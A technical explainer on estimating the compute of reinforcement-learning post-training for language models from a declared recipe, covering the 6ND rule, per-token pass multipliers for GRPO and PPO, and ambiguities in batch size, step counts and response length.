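# Estimating the compute used in reinforcement-learning post-training from a declared recipe

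## What is the 6ND rule, and why does it not cover reinforcement learning?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. During pre-training, a large language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection of documents. The compute for this stage is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the size of the model and D is the amount of text. During post-training, developers adapt the model to particular uses, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The formula must be extended to cover reinforcement learning, and the extended version needs more inputs. An outsider has to take these from the declared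 recipe, which is the set of training settings the developer states, such as the size of the model, the number of attempts per task and the number of steps.

Regulators want compute estimates because some laws attach duties to models above a compute threshold, which is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Outside analysts also want them, including Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models and their training compute. An inspector can also compare an estimate based on a developer's declared recipe with the developer's compute budget to check whether the two are consistent.

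### Where the 6 comes from

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. They sit in large tables called matrices, and the model processes a token by turning it into a list of numbers and multiplying that list by one matrix after another. This computation of the model's output is the forward pass. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication, and one addition puts the product into a running sum, which makes 2 FLOP. A forward pass through N parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token. (Some sources count a multiplication and its addition as a single operation. Epoch AI counts two, in line with the way chip speeds are usually quoted.)

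A forward pass changes nothing in the model. To learn, the training software compares the model's prediction with the token that really came next and works out, for every parameter, how a small change would alter the error. The results are gradients, and the computation that yields them, running through the layers in reverse, is the backward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives its cost from two matrix products at each layer. One product gives the gradients for the layer's own parameters, and the other gives the gradients for the layer's inputs, without which the layer before it could not do its own calculation. Each product costs as much as the forward multiplication did, so the backward pass comes to about 4N FLOP per token. There are small exceptions. The first layer has nothing before it and can skip the second product, so that its backward pass may cost no more than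 its forward pass, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes, but in a network of dozens of layers this hardly matters. Adding 2N and 4N, and multiplying by the number of training tokens D, gives the rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, who studied how a model's accuracy improves with its size, its data and its compute. Their fuller expression for the forward pass had a second term:

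2N + 2 × (layers) × (context length) × (width)

The second term, the attention term, is the compute used to relate each token to the text before it. In a standard design, N is about 12 × (layers) × (width)², where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The attention term is therefore about (context length) / (12 × width) of the main term, where context length is the number of tokens the model takes in at once. Kaplan and colleagues mostly worked with contexts of 1,024 tokens. At that length, the attention term is about 5% of the main term for a model with a width of 1,600, and they left it out.

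Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the same approximation and checked it against a count of every kind of matrix operation. For six models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, the detailed count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The fit is looser for Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher, while their detailed count was 6.3 × 10²³, a quarter more. For Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues put the difference at only about 6%. Some of the scatter comes from different definitions of N. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it.

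DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient worked example because the company published both inputs. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters and its pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, however, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, here 37 billion. The idle ones do no arithmetic, so N is the active number:

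6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Putting the full 671 billion into the formula would give a result eighteen times too high.

### The second route: counting chip time

One can reach a FLOP figure without knowing anything about parameters or tokens, by starting from the hardware:

C = (number of chips) × (running time) × (peak rate) × (utilisation)

The peak rate is the most operations per second the chip can theoretically perform, and utilisation is the share of that rate the run achieves. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range in language-model training, since chips are idle much of the time until data arrives from memory or an earlier calculation finishes. EleutherAI's *transformer math* combines the two routes in one equation, in which achieved operations per second times training time equals 6ND.

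The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for this chip in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used. At full speed, the cluster would have performed 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is 2.9 × 10²⁴ at 20% utilisation and 8.6 × 10²⁴ at 60%, so the 6ND figure from the recipe, 3.3 × 10²⁴, is near the bottom of that range. Epoch AI states a utilisation of 23% for the run, but it obtained that number by dividing the 6ND figure by the theoretical maximum. A cross-check needs a measured utilisation, because putting the 23% into the hardware formula would just return the 6ND figure.

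Erben and colleagues report that estimates from the recipe and from chip time typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. They recommend chip time as the main measure for regulators because it captures whatever computation took place and reveals less about a developer's methods. However, the recipe gives an estimate before the run starts and shows how much each part of the training contributes, while chip time gives only the total.

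### One round of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems, describes the procedure as a loop. One round of the loop, called a rollout iteration, goes as follows.

1. The training software draws a batch of Q prompts, for instance mathematics questions, from a stock.
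2. The policy generates G separate answers to each prompt. Each complete attempt is a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the policy picks its tokens partly at random.
3. Each rollout receives a reward. A simple program may supply it, by comparing the final answer with the known solution or by running tests on a piece of code. Alternatively a reward model, a neural network trained for the purpose, reads the rollout and outputs a score.
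4. The training software passes the rollouts through the policy again, forward and backward, and changes the parameters so that well-rewarded answers become more likely. Each such change is an update step, and one batch of rollouts may feed several.

The next iteration starts from the updated policy. If rollouts average L tokens and the run has I iterations, the policy generates Q × G × L × I tokens in total.

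Step 4 requires a standard of comparison, because a reward of 1 means little if every attempt at that question earns 1. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the rest of its group of G rollouts. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of four rollouts is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct one gets a weight of about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. This calculation takes almost no compute.

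Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm, trains a second model called the critic, which predicts the reward an answer will earn. The policy learns from the difference between the predicted and actual reward. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath*, and is trained alongside it with its own forward and backward passes. GRPO has no critic, so it avoids this compute. Some of the saved compute may be used for generation, though, since developers often run GRPO with far more rollouts per prompt than the older methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO also does not by itself remove the reward model. Wolfe stresses in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this saving comes from tasks whose answers a program can check, and that the original GRPO experiments did use a reward model.

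Both algorithms also commonly use a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the policy from an earlier point. Training penalises the policy for drifting too far from this copy, and measuring the drift takes a forward pass of the reference model over every rollout.

### What goes wrong with 6ND

The first difficulty in applying the 6ND rule to reinforcement learning is that D is not known in advance. In pre-training, D is the size of a text collection, which the developer fixes before the run. In reinforcement learning, the collection holds only the prompts, and the model generates the answers during training. The *DeepSeekMath* run used about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question and a limit of 1,024 tokens per rollout, so one pass through the questions could produce up to 9.4 billion tokens. The actual number depends on the length of the answers, which can change a great deal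 during a run. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average response from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, grew steadily longer during training.

D may also have two values, one for sampling and one for training, because the software may discard some rollouts or train on the same batch more than once. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) therefore counts the two separately in each iteration, using 2N FLOPs for every token processed in sampling and 6N for every token in the updates. If a recipe states only one token total, readers can't tell which of the two it is.

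Even where the two counts are the same, a factor of 6 is too small. The policy writes one token at a time, and each new token takes a forward pass. (The software stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so it does not have to reprocess the whole text each time.) Generation therefore takes about 2N operations per token, and the update takes the usual 6N. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds the two to get 8N. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) combines pre-training and reinforcement learning in one formula, with 6N for each pre-training token and 8N for each rollout token. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) instead applies 6N to the tokens of each reinforcement-learning step, which covers one forward and one backward pass. If the true figure is 8N, this omits a quarter of the compute.

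The other models used in reinforcement learning also require compute, but N in the original rule doesn't include their parameters. A reference model the same size as the policy adds 2N per token, which brings the total in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) to 10N. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts another 6N for a critic of that size, with 2N for its forward pass and 4N for its backward pass. A reward model's compute depends on its own parameter count, which may differ from the policy's, and *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes that count separately in its formula.

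Finally, Kaplan and colleagues could leave out the attention term because their contexts were short, but responses in reinforcement learning can be long. By their formula, attention adds 2% to the compute of a model of width 4,096 at a context length of 1,024 tokens, and 67% at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training initially limited each response to 32,768 tokens and later doubled that limit.

Measured chip time would cover all of these passes, but converting it into FLOP is harder than in pre-training because generation and updating load the chips differently. Most language models are limited by memory traffic rather than arithmetic when they generate long texts, so utilisation measured during updates is a poor guide to utilisation during generation. *Planner-R1* (2025), a study of training small models to plan with tools, used training software that reported utilisation only for the update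 steps. Its FLOP totals therefore exclude the generation of rollouts and the reference model's passes, which would make up 40% of the full total by the 10N count.

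## How many passes does each rollout token go through?

Published counts for reinforcement learning range from 6N to 10N FLOP per token, although the procedures behind them are much alike. Most of the spread comes from passes that one count includes and another leaves out. It is safer to build the figure from the passes themselves. Take each occasion on which the policy or its frozen copy processes a rollout, charge 2N per token for a forward pass and 4N for a backward pass, and add up the charges. The sum, divided by N, is the multiplier, and the compute for the run is then

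C ≈ multiplier × N × (Q × G × L × I)

where the bracket holds the number of tokens the policy generates. The formula assumes that every generated token also goes into training, which is not always so, and it leaves out the attention term and any model that scores the rollouts.

### Generation and the update

Generation takes 2N and the update takes 6N, which gives a base multiplier of 8. The 6N includes a forward pass over the text the policy has just written, even though generating that text already took one. There are good reasons why the software repeats the pass instead of keeping the earlier results and saving 2N.

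The backward pass needs the intermediate results that each layer produced in the forward pass. Generation software discards nearly all of these once it has picked the next token, keeping only the keys and values that later tokens attend to. Saving the rest would require holding them for every token of every rollout until the rewards arrive, because GRPO cannot weight a rollout until its whole group has been scored. For a thousand rollouts of several thousand tokens each, this would take far more memory than the chips have.

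The two jobs also run in separate programs. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* generated its rollouts with vLLM, a program for producing many texts at once, and trained on them with PyTorch's Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which spreads a model's parameters and gradients over many chips. *Planner-R1* used SGLang to generate its rollouts. The generation program passes only the finished text to the training program, which sends back new parameters after the update. Training therefore needs its own forward pass. This pass processes all of a rollout's tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one after another but takes the same 2N operations per token.

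### Forward passes that only supply probabilities

PPO and GRPO limit how far a single batch can move the policy. For each token, the training software divides the probability under the current policy by the probability under the policy that generated the rollout. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* sets the limit for this ratio at 0.2 above or below 1. Suppose a token in a well-rewarded rollout rises in probability from 0.10 to 0.13 after a few updates. Its ratio is 1.3, above the limit of 1.2, so this batch stops pushing its probability up.

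The generation program can record the old probabilities as it produces each token, without extra compute. However, the training program rounds numbers differently, so it would compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. Training software therefore often runs the old policy over the finished rollouts once more before the first update, which adds 2N per token.

In some runs this pass is unnecessary. If the whole batch goes into a single update, the current and old policies are still identical, so every ratio is 1 and the update's own forward pass supplies the old probabilities. A general-purpose program may run the extra pass anyway. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which trained small models on chess puzzles, used all 256 prompts in each batch for a single update. *SFT-then-RL* collected rollouts for 128 prompts and split them into two mini-batches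 of 64, so the second update began from a policy that had already changed. *BREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models with hints from expert solutions, split each batch of 256 prompts into four mini-batches. The main runs in *Reuse your FLOPs* had no ratio to compute because they used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm whose formula doesn't include one.

The frozen reference model adds another 2N. One forward pass per batch is enough even if the policy trains on the batch several times, because neither the text nor the reference model changes in between. The pass takes the same compute however weak the penalty for drifting is, so *Understanding Reasoning*, *Scaling Behaviors* and Zhang and colleagues all need the full 2N even though they set the penalty's coefficient to just 0.001. Only a recipe that drops the penalty altogether avoids the 2N, as *SFT-then-RL*, *Reuse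 your FLOPs* and *Planner-R1* did.

### Batch reuse and the critic

Once a batch exists, the policy can train on it more than once. Each further use costs another 6N, because the parameters have changed in the meantime and both the forward and the backward pass must run again. Generation, the old-policy pass and the reference pass take place only once per batch. If E is the number of times each rollout token goes through the update, then

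multiplier = 2 + 2 (with an old-policy pass) + 2 (with a reference model) + 6E

E is easy to confuse with the number of update steps per batch. Zhang and colleagues split each batch into four mini-batches and so take four update steps, but each rollout belongs to only one mini-batch, so E is 1. With the reference model and an old-policy pass, the multiplier is 12. Setting E to 4 would give 30, which is 2.5 times the correct value.

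Repeated prompts can cause the same confusion. *Scaling Behaviors* tested whether a small set of mathematics problems could replace a large one when the total number of training samples was fixed. Going through the same problems 25 times did not noticeably hurt performance, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100. The policy writes new answers in every round, so each round needs its own generation and the multiplier does not change. "Epoch" can mean either another round of the same prompts or another use of the same rollouts. In *sGPO*, a method for spending fewer rollouts on easy questions, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) specify that their second epoch uses the same data with fresh rollouts.

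A PPO critic also runs one forward pass over each rollout to predict the reward, which takes 2N per token if the critic is as large as the policy. Each training use of the rollout then takes another 6N per token. Together these add 2 + 6E to the multiplier, or 8 when each batch is used once. *Neural Thickets* counts 6N for the critic, which is correct only if the software uses the same forward pass for the prediction and the critic's update. If the critic is a different size from the policy, its own parameter count replaces N.

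### From settings to multiplier

The table gives the multiplier for the commonest combinations of settings. The last column adds an equal-sized critic with separate prediction and training passes.

| Reference model | Old-policy pass | Uses of each batch (E) | Multiplier | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| no | yes | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| yes | no | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| yes | yes | 1 | 12 | 20 |
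| no | yes | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| yes | yes | 2 | 18 | 32 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 30 | 56 |

Two combinations in the table give 10, so if a paper states "10N" without a breakdown, readers can't tell whether the run had a reference model. E affects the total far more than either optional forward pass. If a recipe doesn't mention the reference model, the estimate is uncertain by 2N, but if it doesn't mention batch reuse, the estimate may be uncertain by 6N or 18N.

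As an example, take the longer of the two reinforcement-learning runs in *SFT-then-RL*. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 rollout iterations, with 128 prompts per iteration and 8 rollouts per prompt. Responses averaged about 5,000 tokens at the start and about 3,700 at the end. With an average of 4,200, which is the figure the paper uses for its shorter run, the policy generated

128 × 8 × 4,200 × 500 ≈ 2.15 × 10⁹ tokens

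There was no reference model and no critic. Each batch fed two updates, so an old-policy pass is likely, and with a single use of each batch the multiplier is 10:

10 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.15 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Without the old-policy pass, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁰.

### The published conventions compared

Papers from 2025 and 2026 would give quite different totals for such a run. To show the full range, suppose the run also had a reference model. All the passes together would then come to 12N.

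| Source | FLOP per token | Passes included | Total for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Behaviors* | 6N | update | 0.9 × 10²⁰ |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6N | update | 0.9 × 10²⁰ |
| *SFT-then-RL* | 8N | generation, update | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| *Reuse your FLOPs* | 2N if sampled, 6N if updated | generation, update | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| *Understanding Reasoning* | 10N | generation, reference, update | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
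| Full count | 12N | generation, old policy, reference, update | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

The highest total is twice the lowest, for the same model, the same text and the same number of steps. Differences in software do not explain the gap, since four of the five papers in the table name verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, as their training software. Differences in the algorithm do not explain all of it either. *Scaling Behaviors* and *Understanding Reasoning* both ran GRPO with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, but one counts 6N and the other 10N.

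The rule in *Understanding Reasoning* is the most complete of the five. It falls to 8N for a run without a reference model, and it counts both prompt and response tokens. It has no term for an old-policy pass, which is defensible for a study with one update per batch. *SFT-then-RL* counts only response tokens, which is another reason its totals are slightly low, although prompts are short compared with answers of 4,200 tokens.

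*Reuse your FLOPs* has the most adaptable rule because it counts sampling and updates separately. Tokens from a batch used twice count twice in the update tally, while tokens from a discarded rollout count only in the sampling tally. The rule also covers work done before the run. The method needs one correct solution to each hard problem, which the researchers obtained by sampling from the starting model until an answer was right, so a problem that took R attempts adds R forward passes. Adding 2N for the reference model and another 2N for the old-policy pass would make the rule complete for GRPO.

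Zhang and colleagues count a GRPO update with eight rollouts as eight forward and eight backward passes, which gives 6N per token and leaves out generation. Their method also has an extra stage. When all eight rollouts for a question fail, the software searches for a suitable hint by giving the model part of an expert solution, generating a new group of answers, and lengthening or shortening the hint according to the result. They count these additional rollouts at 4N per token, although by their own rule a forward pass takes 2N. A search token therefore counts for two-thirds as much as an ordinary token, when in a full count it would be one-sixth (2N against 12N). This overstates the search's compute relative to ordinary training, so the saving of roughly 75% that they report may be too low.

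We can try to infer the number of passes from the compute totals that Sudalairaj and colleagues report. Before training, they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each of 14,116 problems eight times to measure the problems' difficulty. This required only generation, at 2N per token, and used 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their baseline, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, also used eight rollouts per problem and took 22.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. If the baseline went through the problems twice, as their own method did, each round used about seven times as much compute as the preliminary run, which would imply 14N per token. But DAPO has no reference model, so we would expect 8N or 10N. At 10N, the totals fit only if the policy generated about 40% more text per round than in the preliminary run. This is possible, since answers may have grown longer during training and DAPO discards some groups of rollouts after generating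 them. The totals alone are not enough to tell whether the additional compute went to more passes per token or to more tokens.

### When the convention changes a result

Within a single study, a low multiplier often does no harm. *Scaling Behaviors* fits a law of the form

log(loss) = −k × log(C) + constant

If the true compute is twice the stated C at every point, the constant rises by k × log 2 and the slope k does not change. The comparison of model sizes also still holds, because the error is the same factor for all of them.

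The way rollout passes are counted affects comparisons that mix tokens that go through different passes. *SFT-then-RL* compares a short version of its own procedure with LUFFY, a method that trains on seven of the model's rollouts and one expert solution for each question. The short version uses two-thirds of its compute for supervised fine-tuning, which is ordinary training on fixed text at 6N per token, while LUFFY uses most of its compute for rollouts. By the paper's 8N rule, LUFFY needs 6.65 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the short version 3.63 × 10¹⁹, a ratio of 1.8. The ratio drops to 1.6 if rollouts count at 6N and rises to 2.0 if they count at 10N. The short version uses less compute in all three cases, but the size of its advantage depends partly on how rollout tokens are counted.

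The multiplier also affects the estimated split of compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning*, the best share for reinforcement learning in a 20-million-parameter model rose from 5% to 32% of total compute as the budget grew. Counting rollouts at 6N instead of 10N would make those shares 3% and 22%. Readers therefore need to check the multiplier before using a published figure for reinforcement learning's share of a model's training compute.

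Methods that replace training with generation are especially sensitive to which passes are counted. Sudalairaj and colleagues report that their method cuts total compute from 22.3 × 10¹⁸ to 8.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a factor of 2.5, with the preliminary pass included. A convention that counts only updates would assign that pass zero FLOP, making the factor appear to be 3.1.

### FLOP counters in training software

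Many training programs print a utilisation figure while they run, which is usually calculated from an assumed FLOP count rather than from a measurement of the arithmetic performed. The software multiplies the number of tokens in an update by roughly 6N, then divides by the time the update took and by the peak rate of the chips. Converting the figure back into FLOP therefore returns the 6N count, as it does with Epoch AI's 23% for DeepSeek-V3. The figure also omits activation recomputation, which repeats part of the forward pass during the update to save memory.

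*Planner-R1* reconstructed its totals from verl's figures in this way. It reports that a model with 8 billion parameters needed 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a level of performance that took a 32-billion-parameter model 7.6 × 10²⁰. These totals cover only the updates. *Planner-R1* trained without a reference model, so if only generation is missing, the missing share is a quarter of the full count of 8N, rather than the 40% that the 10N count gives, and the corrected totals are 2.8 × 10²⁰ and 1.0 × 10²¹. If the software also ran an old-policy pass, they are 3.5 × 10²⁰ and 1.3 × 10²¹. Either correction multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the smaller model's advantage remains about 3.5 times.

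An analyst can also overestimate the compute from the same printed figure, by multiplying the utilisation of the updates by the length of the whole iteration. Generation often takes up much of an iteration and runs at a lower utilisation, so this calculation counts arithmetic that the chips did not perform. The result may well exceed the full count, by an amount that depends on how slow the generation was.

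## How many tokens does a run generate and train on?

When the policy answers each prompt in a single response, as it does with a mathematics question, the number of generated tokens is the product given earlier:

generated tokens = I × Q × G × L

The number of tokens a run generates is iterations × prompts per iteration × rollouts per prompt × mean response length over the whole run. Tasks that involve tools need extra terms because the policy does not write all the text in their rollouts.

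The developer chooses I, Q and G before the run, but L is a result of the run. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a model family released with its training data and code, gives figures for all four. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for 750 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 768,000 rollouts. Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, so the run generated about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ tokens. The developers later continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1, so a recipe for the first version covers only about a third of the reinforcement-learning steps behind the second.

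The total depends only on the product of Q and G, which is the number of rollouts per iteration. If a developer declares that number, an outsider can calculate the generated tokens without knowing how many prompts the rollouts came from. The split between Q and G matters only when correcting for discarded rollouts and for prompt text.

### What "batch size" and "step" can mean

Some recipes give the batch size in prompts and others give it in rollouts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which trains small models on 17,000 mathematics problems, states a training batch size of 512 and a group size of 16. An iteration has 512 rollouts if the batch size is in rollouts, or 8,192 if it is in prompts.

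The same report can give batch size in prompts for one run and in rollouts for another. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect's report on a model with over 100 billion parameters, gives the main run "a batch size of 256 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt". For a small test run on web-research questions, it gives a group size of 16 and "a total batch size of 512", which is probably in rollouts. The test had about 2,200 training questions and 122 steps. At 512 rollouts, or 32 prompts, per step, it would make just under two passes through the questions, compared with 28 passes at 512 prompts per step.

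*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger case. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to examine how results improve with compute, and combined the best settings into a recipe called ScaleRL. The standard batch is 768 rollouts, 16 for each of 48 prompts. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps. The main text gives its batch size as "2048 prompts", but an appendix lists batch sizes of 512, 768 and 2,048 side by side, which suggests that all three count rollouts. The run generated about 15 million rollouts if the 2,048 counts rollouts, or about 242 million if it counts prompts with 16 rollouts each.

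The smaller number is more likely. The paper describes its larger batches as 2.5 times the standard size, which is roughly the ratio of 2,048 to 768. The GPU-hours also support the smaller number. The standard runs completed about 1,000 steps in 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 500 rollouts per GPU-hour. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, so its rate was about 150 rollouts per GPU-hour if the batch was counted in rollouts and 2,400 if it was counted in prompts. Longer responses could explain at least part of a slowdown, but it is hard to see what would make the same model almost five times faster.

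"Step" is ambiguous whenever one batch of rollouts feeds several updates. Khatri and colleagues tested a set-up in which the policy generated rollouts for 384 prompts at a time and the training software split them into eight updates of 48 prompts. At 16 rollouts per prompt, a thousand steps would mean 768,000 rollouts if a step is an update, and 6.1 million if it is a rollout iteration. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for long research tasks on the web, gives both counts for its run, in which 80 asynchronous training steps correspond to 320 optimisation steps. The settings for the 7-billion-parameter chat model in *Olmo 3* show 450 training steps and four mini-batches, which could mean 57,600 rollouts if a step is an update, or 230,400 if it is a rollout iteration.

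*Magistral* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from Mistral, avoids both problems by counting everything in sequences (rollouts). Its batch size is the number of sequences collected before the generating model receives new parameters, and its mini-batch size is the number used for a single update.

To see how the two ambiguities combine, suppose a developer declares the following: 7 billion parameters, batch size 512, 16 rollouts per prompt, four mini-batches, 1,000 steps, and a mean response of 4,000 tokens. There is no reference model. Since each batch feeds four updates, an old-policy pass is likely and the multiplier is 10. The recipe has four readings:

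| Batch counted in | A step is | Rollouts | Generated tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Passes through 50,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollouts | an update | 128,000 | 0.5 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ | 0.16 |
| rollouts | an iteration | 512,000 | 2.0 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.64 |
| prompts | an update | 2.0 million | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 5.7 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| prompts | an iteration | 8.2 million | 3.3 × 10¹⁰ | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 10 |

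The highest total is 64 times the lowest, a far bigger gap than any disagreement over forward passes could produce. The last column can help identify the correct reading. If the developer also states that the run made about two and a half passes through a set of 50,000 prompts, only the third reading fits. The same check works on the standard ScaleRL runs, which had about 52,000 training prompts. At 48 prompts per step, one pass should take about 1,100 steps, and Khatri and colleagues put the first pass at roughly 1,000.

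### Why response length is the hardest factor

The settings of a run do not determine how long its responses will be. *Olmo 3* compares two early base models under reinforcement learning on mathematics. The responses of one gradually grew longer, while those of the other, whose earlier training included too little reasoning text, stayed at about the same length. An outsider could not have predicted this difference from the reinforcement-learning settings alone.

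Response length does not always rise during training. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3*, it dipped slightly and then rose slowly, probably because earlier training had already taught the model to write long chains of reasoning. It fell by about a quarter in the longer *SFT-then-RL* run, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had no such earlier training, produced steadily longer responses. *INTELLECT-3* treats growth as the normal case. Its developers had reached a sequence length of 48,000 tokens but found that some of the harder tasks needed at least 64,000. To fit the longer sequences, they had to move some of the training software's intermediate results out of the chips' memory.

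L is an average over the whole run, so an estimate based on the length at any one moment can be wrong. If responses grow steadily from 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, L is 8,000, and an estimate from the final length is 50% too high. If they stay at 4,000 for half the run and then grow steadily to 12,000, L is 6,000, and the midpoint between the first and last values is a third too high. A developer who declares a single mean should say which iterations it covers.

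Recipes nearly always state the maximum length, but this gives little more than an upper limit on L. In *Olmo 3*, the mean of 14,628 tokens is 45% of the 32,768 maximum, so using the maximum would overstate the tokens by a factor of 2.2. *INTELLECT-3* states a maximum of 65,536 tokens, including the prompt, but its account of the reinforcement-learning stage gives neither a mean length nor a total number of steps. A step of 4,096 rollouts can therefore contain up to 2.7 × 10⁸ tokens, but would contain only 4 × 10⁷ if responses averaged 10,000. Each step took about 1,500 seconds, and the whole project, including supervised fine-tuning and trial runs, lasted two months, so there were fewer than about 3,500 steps. Multiplying this limit by the maximum tokens per step gives just under 10¹² tokens, and the real total may well be a small fraction of that.

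### Truncated responses

When a response reaches the maximum length, the software cuts it off. The policy has still computed every token up to the cut, so truncated responses each take more compute than any others. Suppose the limit is 14,336 tokens, 5% of responses reach it, and the rest average 7,000 tokens. The mean is then about 7,370 tokens, and the truncated 5% account for nearly 10% of all generated tokens.

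Khatri and colleagues report truncation rates in detail because high rates coincided with failed training. With batches of 768 rollouts, runs in which 10% to 15% of responses hit the length limit typically became unstable, and their performance did not recover without intervention. ScaleRL kept the rate below 5% for more than 90% of training on the 8-billion-parameter model. With the larger batch, responses were longer on average and the rate came close to 7% at times. With a limit of about 34,000 tokens, the rate rose briefly to 4% and then fell below 2%. A larger mixture-of-experts model stayed below 2% throughout.

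Truncation rates are this low partly because the software cuts long reasoning short. At a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens of reasoning, it inserts a notice that time is up, and the model then has up to 2,048 tokens for its solution. Long responses therefore usually end a little before the limit. A low truncation rate shows only that few responses reached the limit, and the mean length could still be 3,000 tokens or 10,000.

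Developers also differ on whether to train on truncated responses. ScaleRL leaves them out of the effective batch. The first version of the experiments on untuned base models in *Olmo 3* did the same, which initially seemed to speed up training because there were fewer responses to process. But excluding truncated responses weakens the training pressure to keep responses short. Responses grew longer on average, and the extra generation outweighed the saving, so the developers went back to training on truncated responses. Excluding truncated responses can therefore change L as well as the number of trained tokens.

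### Groups in which every answer scores alike

Because GRPO judges each answer against its group's average, a group whose G answers are all right or all wrong teaches the policy nothing. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability of such a group for a prompt that the policy solves with probability p:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance of solving the prompt | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
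|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | below 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 80% or 20% | 17% | 2.8% | almost 0 |
| 95% or 5% | 66% | 44% | 3.8% |
| 99% or 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The expected share for a whole run is the average of this expression over the prompts, not its value at the average p. If half the prompts have a 95% chance of success and half have 5%, the expected share at G = 8 is 66%, but putting the average p of 50% into the formula gives 0.8%. On very hard problems, the loss can be large even with bigger groups. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a hard set of problems at least once in 16 attempts, so roughly two-thirds of groups of that size would contain no correct answer.

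Recipes handle these groups differently. Plain GRPO may send them through the update, where they use the full 6N FLOPs per token and change nothing unless the run has a drift penalty, which still applies to them. ScaleRL removes them from the loss and continues with a smaller batch. *DAPO* (2025) keeps only prompts with at least one right and one wrong answer and refills the batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes this procedure as drawing further batches of prompts until there are enough usable groups. *Olmo 3* puts DAPO's oversampling at three times the number of prompts in a training batch. Olmo 3's own system also refills the batch, but it replaces discarded groups continuously instead of drawing a fixed surplus.

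Few reports give what share of its rollouts a run discarded. When Khatri and colleagues reproduced DAPO for comparison, they generated 1,280 rollouts per batch and dropped the uninformative groups without refilling the batch. More than 768 rollouts remained, so the discarded share was below 40%. This share can also change during a run, because an improving policy answers more prompts correctly on every attempt. ScaleRL counters this by permanently removing any prompt the policy has solved in at least 90% of attempts.

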